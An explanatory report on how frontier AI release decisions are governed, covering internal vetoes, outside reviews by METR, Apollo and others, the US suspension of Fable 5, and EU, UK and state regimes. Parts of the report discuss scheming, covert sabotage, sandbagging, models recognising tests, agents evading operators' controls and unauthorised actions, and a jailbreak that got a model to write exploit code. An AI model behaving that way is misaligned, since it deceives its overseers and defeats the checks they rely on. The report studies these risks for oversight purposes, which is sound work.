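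The published policies are weakest on people whose job is to challenge management. At the end of 2025, only Anthropic documented a post similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve policies described no role for internal auditors. An internal auditor would check whether the company had followed its own procedure, for example whether the advisory group received the Safeguards Report before the launch, but would not repeat the biology tests. Some companies may have auditors who do this without mentioning it in their policies, but outsiders cannot count on these checks because the companies have not promised to make them.

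### Should someone else hold a veto?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who makes the final decision also runs the business. One good reason for this is that the chief executive can weigh the risk against the benefits and pay to reduce the risk. A safety officer with a veto could insist on three more reviewers for Heron but might have no budget to hire them. Responsibility is also clearer when one person decides. If a launch goes badly after five departments have approved it, each can say it relied on the others.

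Supporters of executive decisions also point to speed, because a company that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to act within hours. OpenAI lets its advisory group handle urgent cases on a fast track. But this mainly supports letting someone stop a model quickly. The chief executive could still withdraw a model at once under a rule that nobody can launch one without the safety team's consent.

The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes that four separate groups should all have to approve a potentially risky release or a decision to continue development past a checkpoint. Each group could also halt work immediately in an emergency. The commentary cites Challenger as a disaster that such a veto would have prevented, because the engineers could only advise and the people deciding were under pressure.

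The Challenger disaster only partly supports the proposal. Thiokol's head of engineering gave in to pressure from within his company, and he might have given up a formal veto in the same way. A veto protects against this only if its holder is independent of the people who want to launch. The commentary concedes that a company can easily ignore the arrangement if it isn't committed to it.

Requiring several approvals can also block more safe launches. Suppose four groups must each approve a launch, and each would object to 60% of dangerous launches and 5% of safe ones. If their judgements are independent, together they will block 97% of the dangerous launches (1 − 0.4⁴) but also 19% of the safe ones (1 − 0.95⁴). If they all read the same report and make the same mistakes, they will block only 60% of the dangerous launches, the same as one group would. Requiring four approvals instead of one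 therefore helps only if the groups have some evidence or expertise of their own.

People who hold a veto could be too cautious, because they are likely to be blamed for a disaster they allowed, while few people will notice the benefits lost when they block a safe model. The chief executive has the opposite incentive, since delay costs the company money at once and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. According to Constantin, OpenAI described the changes to its Preparedness work as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued the company in November 2026 and alleged that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. The conflict of interest exists whether or not a court accepts these allegations.

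Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls on models that could automate AI research, strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. But its own policy on releases relies on the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

A board is the obvious place for a veto because it can already dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board can reverse a release, and according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the full board will receive periodic safety briefings. But if the directors first hear of an objection at a briefing three weeks after launch, a reversal may come too late to prevent the harm.

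A short delay would solve much of this without giving the advisers a permanent veto. If the advisory group, or perhaps any two of its members, objected to a release, the company would wait five working days. The chief executive would answer the objection in writing, and the board's safety committee would read both documents before the launch, while it could still use its existing power to affect the release. The chief executive would remain responsible for the decision, and most releases would not be delayed. The case for requiring the committee's consent every time is stronger for publishing weights, which nobody can reverse.

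## What does review by outside experts add?

If a developer's advisers object to a release and its chief executive disagrees, the directors may not know enough about biology or hacking to tell who is right. Outside experts can help by testing the model, reviewing the developer's argument that the model is safe, or checking whether the developer followed its own procedure.

Testers would attack the safeguards of Heron, the invented model described earlier, and report any way around them. Experts reviewing the argument would ask how the risk team arrived at a 0.5% chance of a billion-dollar attack. Someone checking procedure would find out whether the chief executive had the team's page before deciding. A company could do well on one of these reviews and badly on another, for instance if it followed its procedure carefully but relied on a worthless estimate.

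In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release it. Outside testers bring specialist knowledge and new ideas for attacks. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings tested. So someone also has to check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its tests.

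### Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much outsiders can do with little more than published documents. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and would need situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

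Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case for Gemini, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but they had little other contact. Each reviewer first read the case alone. The reviewers then worked together to check its scope, make their own list of ways Gemini could cause harm, and look for flaws in every step of the argument. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own safety case.

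The reviewers read DeepMind's safety framework and its published description of the model but still could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was only research, the gaps they found matter less, but then the public has not seen the argument DeepMind relied on.

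DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers thought DeepMind has to state what scale of harm it means until society agrees. They used their own definition, a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The case also did not describe the system. It did not specify whether "AI model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. It covered "internal deployment", which could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who work on Search and Android. A model with access to such widely used products has more ways to cause harm than one used only by a small research team.

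One important premise had almost no support. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the point. They offered two counterexamples:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
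- In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of over $460 million.

Neither accident required anyone to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure still casts doubt on the premise.

Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. This was partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The argument that Gemini lacked these abilities also needed to include the conditions that would invalidate it, since DeepMind was working to improve some of them.

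The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit and blamed its gaps on the state of the field rather than on DeepMind in particular. They did not show that Gemini was dangerous. But they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material they would have expected DeepMind to supply. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

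### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much closer contact with Anthropic. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions its judgement would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

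Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic resolved some issues through these revisions and others by explaining things to METR. At METR's suggestion, it also told readers more about the information it had redacted. METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue a bad goal without revealing this in its written reasoning.

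Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion but had two main objections. Opus 4.6 may have recognised that some behaviour tests were artificial, and Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a small staff survey. Anthropic also disclosed privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at covert sabotage. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

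METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also discusses the staff survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

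In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from private correspondence with Anthropic, and readers could not have discovered it from the public report. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. It also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for very low probabilities.

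METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on the original evidence alone. It based its agreement that the risk was very low on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. In the sabotage review, METR also drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was low-risk more than it supports the analysis Anthropic acted on.

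These reviews also depended on Anthropic's honesty. For example, METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. After the pilot, METR acknowledged that its practices would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. GovAI, a research organisation, similarly notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### When Anthropic must have its reports reviewed

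Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. This means the model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress is accelerating dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.
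- Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that this is the case.

The bar for mandatory review is high, and a model that crossed only the biology threshold would not meet it. Anthropic says it is working towards regular public reviews, and METR has already reviewed reports on models below the research threshold. The trust can also request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report.

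Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, but needs the trust's approval. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish their criticisms.

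The outside reviewers' comments may arrive after the decision. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on 1 June and send it to the board and the trust on 3 June. The reviewers should receive it by 10 June, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days, by 10 July. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release until the comments arrive. Anthropic's staff usually ask trusted outsiders for feedback on the draft, and the chief executive sees whatever feedback is available, but this is less than a full review. Anthropic says it will try to have full reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

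Thirty days is also fairly short. METR began reviewing the research section on 6 March 2026 and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April, more than seven weeks later.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This check would find that a report never reached the trust, but not that a survey's answer choices were badly designed.

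### What evaluators receive

Evaluators who test a model before release often have less time than METR had for these reviews. When Opus 4.6 came out, critics complained that outside testers were getting only days with new models. A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but probably not to investigate a strange result and test again.

Evaluators also need the right version of the model. By the time METR finished its review of Anthropic's research section, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the findings did not apply. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly avoided this problem because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, along with the models' raw written reasoning. The report assessed the danger from AI agents used inside the companies, and testing only public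 models could have missed the most capable of these agents.

The four companies also shared private evidence about how they control these agents. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR also says it left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report notes otherwise. A statement like this lets readers who will never see the private evidence know whether the missing parts matter.

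Anthropic had more control over METR's review of its research section. It could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR said it wanted future agreements to let developers redact sensitive details but not block a review.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator can follow a model's development and question the people training it, so the review can start before the company has a finished product to defend.

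Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

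The six-member METR team that Anthropic announced on 15 October has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. Its members cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic also said that it gives less access to evaluators it knows less well. Reuters reported that SecureBio, for instance, was reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

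OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI's control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them into doing so.
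3. They have not tried it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. A stricter rule applies to what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

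*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The published terms support this criticism, since OpenAI will provide selected models and data for each investigation. Apollo could still usefully answer its four questions, but it would be less likely to notice a problem that nobody had asked it to investigate.

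| Review | Time | What the outsiders could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind | Three months, part-time | Mainly published documents | DeepMind could comment on a draft |
| METR on Anthropic's research section | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Survey questions, an internal critique and some monitoring results | Anthropic could veto the review |
| METR on four companies | Assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026 | The most capable internal models and private evidence | Companies approved the disclosure of private evidence |
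| METR inside Anthropic | Announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some statements |

### Leaks, cost and dependence

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies considered having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Anthropic's arrangement with METR relies partly on keeping the embedded team's work separate. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it. Anthropic also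 says it will generally try to share details of a model's design when the stakes justify it.

A trade secret can also be important evidence about risk. This has caused few problems in the published reviews so far, but it could cause more if a secret makes a model look dangerous. METR thought that revealing the five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving public understanding, although METR would have published part of one.

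The financial cost of outside review is modest. The 150 or so engineers Anthropic moved to security and related work in spring 2026 would do about 35 person-months of work in a week, enough for eight reviews the size of the DeepMind one. Skilled reviewers and time before launch are harder to find. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right that they will miss things. But METR found real errors in its earlier reviews without auditing the whole company, and a team that already knows the systems should need less time to assess each new model.

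Evaluators also depend on developers for access, and sometimes for income. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its work with developers, but that companies have given it access and free use of their models. A developer that dislikes a review could decline to offer the same access next time.

Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, has closer commercial ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund Faculty's work. Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still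 has a reason to protect the partnership. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, though they would still need Anthropic to give them access.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these will reveal little if employees think they could be fired for talking.

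## How do governments prepare their own analysis of a release?

Governments can know things that private evaluators don't. An intelligence agency may have learned that foreign hackers are trying to obtain a particular model, and its staff already have the clearances to discuss it. Some governments can also stop a release. In June 2026 the US government restricted two releases within two weeks of each other, before it had finished designing its process for reviewing releases.

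### The American review process

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director bases this decision on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop.

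The developer of a covered model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows the partner phase, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days. If the government received a model on 1 March and used the full 30 days, and partners then used it for six weeks, the public would get it around 12 May.

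The order covers only part of what a decision-maker needs. It requires officials to judge how good a model is at hacking, but the benchmark does not cover biology. It does not require them to estimate the benefits of a release or compare ways of releasing the model. The order also rules out using the process to create a mandatory licence.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power. Anthropic had launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of vetted partners. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with White House officials about something else. Fortune (2026) reported that he mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell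 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

At least five other companies had contacted senior officials by the next morning, according to an Axios report summarised by The Decoder. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting of senior White House officials, and the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic refused. Shortly after 5pm on 12 June, the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, and gave it 90 minutes to comply.

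Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) also lists officials' reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access, which would help explain why they chose an order aimed at foreigners. Officials did not explain this to Anthropic at the time. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

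The government had some analysis of its own, because its staff had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's teams also took part. Together, the testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It is unclear whether the officials who met on 12 June consulted any of them.

The most useful estimate for that meeting would have been of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other available models already create. Anthropic later gave the same task to other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, Amazon's method gave hackers almost nothing new. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, and its statement on 12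 June had not mentioned the exploit code. But the basic check is quick. Anthropic had already compared Fable's findings with those of other public models by the evening of the order, and a government analyst with the same report could have done so too.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She called the government's response wildly disproportionate because people use prompts like these to defend software.

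Officials could reasonably reply that they can reverse a shutdown but not undo what hackers have learned. They also could not be sure on 12 June that the method they had heard about was the worst one. Given warnings from six companies, a short pause might have been sensible even if the danger was probably small. That argument supports a pause of a few days better than the nearly three weeks the public went without Fable 5.

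The order also affected far more people than it named. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the American security teams using Mythos 5 to protect their systems. Analysts should catch this kind of problem when they estimate resources, by asking how Anthropic would identify foreign users and how long it would need to build a system to do so.

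More of the analysis, and most of the search for alternatives, came after the order. The following Monday, Anthropic met staff from Cairncross's office and from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main team for testing AI models. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, the Commerce Department was willing to restore Fable 5 to consumers on certain conditions. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the NSA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, also took part in technical discussions.

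Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including one to look for security risks proactively. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for testing.

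Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government could approve the organisations using it. Officials therefore had an option between leaving a model open and closing it to everyone, and they took it two weeks after the shutdown.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, before the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to start with a short list of trusted partners and would approve access "customer by customer". Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of conversations with Cairncross's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

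The officials were in a better position than on 12 June. OpenAI had shown them its plans and what the models could do, and no customer would lose a product they already relied on. A staged release also let OpenAI's partners start work while the government learned more. But judging each customer requires different information from judging a model. Officials would need to know how a company intended to use GPT-5.6, how well it protected its accounts, and what would go undefended if they refused it access. A government may know which power companies hackers are targeting, but OpenAI probably knows more about how its customers use its products.

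OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June and gave the government details of the partners but did not name them publicly. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers", in a post quoted by TechCentral. The company called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability "in the coming weeks" and said this level of government oversight should not become permanent.

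### Secret criteria

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, criticized both restrictions in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* as amounting to a licensing system without published standards. The post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, though OpenAI had an obvious interest in the subject. Ball thought the government was right to worry about catastrophic risks, but he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, so officials would keep refusing. He also pointed out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. On that view, each week of delay is expensive, and officials who never see an estimate of the cost have little reason to hurry.

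In early August the White House finished the framework that the executive order required. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, leaving other companies, researchers and allied governments to guess at them. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

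There is a good case for keeping part of a government's analysis secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers judge and improve their own systems. Published tests also lose their value, because developers may train models on the questions, deliberately or not. A columnist at Semafor adds that early access is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new ways to attack and defend computers, which it would want to keep private anyway. He doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so he thinks the government does not have much of a safety standard to keep secret.

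Critics object to how much else is secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria officials use or how they reach their conclusions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

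The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the rest of the framework to be secret. The NSA could therefore keep its benchmark questions and scores secret while the White House published who makes the decision, how long it takes, which kinds of ability matter and what a developer can do after an unfavourable result.

### Who does the testing

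CAISI would be the natural place for much of this work. It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its staff test models before release, including versions with few or no safeguards. But the June order lets the NSA's director decide which models to cover, and gives the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, only a consulting role in setting up the process.

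CAISI is also small and unsettled. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put its budget in November at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $250,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has also been its acting director since then. Ball mentions reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not communicate with other agencies.

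CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), which Republican senator Ted Budd sent on 26 June, cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had ordered this. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible, because its findings help companies and other researchers. In August, members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped.

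Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think a closer link could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, because a finding that goes straight to the White House is more likely to reach someone who can act on it, but its writers may be more cautious about what they include. Publishing the finding would give them some protection, because anyone could compare it with the decision.

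The centre still publishes some work under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. CAISSI also worked with Scale AI on 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models on them, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when the models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it. This work gives officials better tests, but it does not show the public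 how any particular release decision was made.

### Testing in the UK

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It cannot block a release, so its influence depends on giving developers useful findings early enough to act on.

The institute tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch on 9 June, early enough for Anthropic to use the findings. Anthropic publicised the overall result, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, in its statement on 12 June. Readers therefore had to rely on the developer's summary of a government test, at a time when the developer badly needed good news.

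The institute also publishes findings itself, as it did in August with its report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. By then Anthropic's partners had been able to use the model for part of the summer. The report could improve the rules for using Mythos 5, but it came too late to inform the original release decision.

### Model reports in the EU

The European Union relies more on documents. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they put one of their most advanced models on the European market. The office can accept an interim report if the full one is up to 15 working days late. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show they comply with the binding AI Act.

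The report describes the model, the risks the company identified, its tests and its safeguards. It includes any reports by independent outside evaluators, or explains why there are none. The section on reasons for proceeding comes closest to a decision package. In it, the company has to:

- justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used;
- list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
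- describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders contributed to the decision.

This explains why OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has similar requirements. If the hypothetical company behind Heron launched in Europe, it would have to explain why a 0.5% chance of a billion-dollar attack was acceptable, but would not have to show that it had compared an immediate launch with a limited one. A company's report could therefore be complete even if its release decision was poor.

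The AI Office does not approve the report before release. It can ask for more information, and it can test the model itself if the documents are not enough. If a test raises serious and substantiated concern, the European Commission can require the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A regulator who first reads the report on launch day will be using them on a model that people already have, and withdrawal would achieve little if the weights have been published.

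### State laws and the White House accord

American states mainly require disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

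California's more unusual rule requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives officials some warning before a release, though the summary may arrive long after staff began using the model. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

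New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Neither state's officials approve releases in advance.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for the companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The auditors could help, especially if they check whether a chief executive saw unfavourable findings before a launch. But Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role is left for government testing if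 companies are also encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators.

### What each government can do

| Regime | What officials receive | When | Who examines it | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | The model itself | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | The NSA and other agencies | None under the June order |
| US export controls | No set material; for Fable 5, warnings from companies | At any time | No set process | Can bar foreign users, which closed Fable 5 to everyone |
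| UK | Early access to some models and safeguards | Often before release | AI Security Institute | None |
| EU | A detailed report on the model | By release, or up to 15 working days later | AI Office | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California | Published reports, and summaries of internal risks | At release, and about every three months | Office of Emergency Services, for internal risks | None, but can seek penalties |
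| New York (from 2027) | Similar published reports | At release | New office within the financial regulator | None, but can seek penalties |
| White House accord | Nothing specified publicly | Not specified | The company's auditor and board committee | None |

The regimes with the best early access to models have no power to act on what they find, while officials who can stop a model get their information late or without a fixed procedure. If a British tester found a serious flaw two weeks before launch, they could only try to persuade the developer to act. An official at the AI Office could do much more, but probably only after customers had the model.

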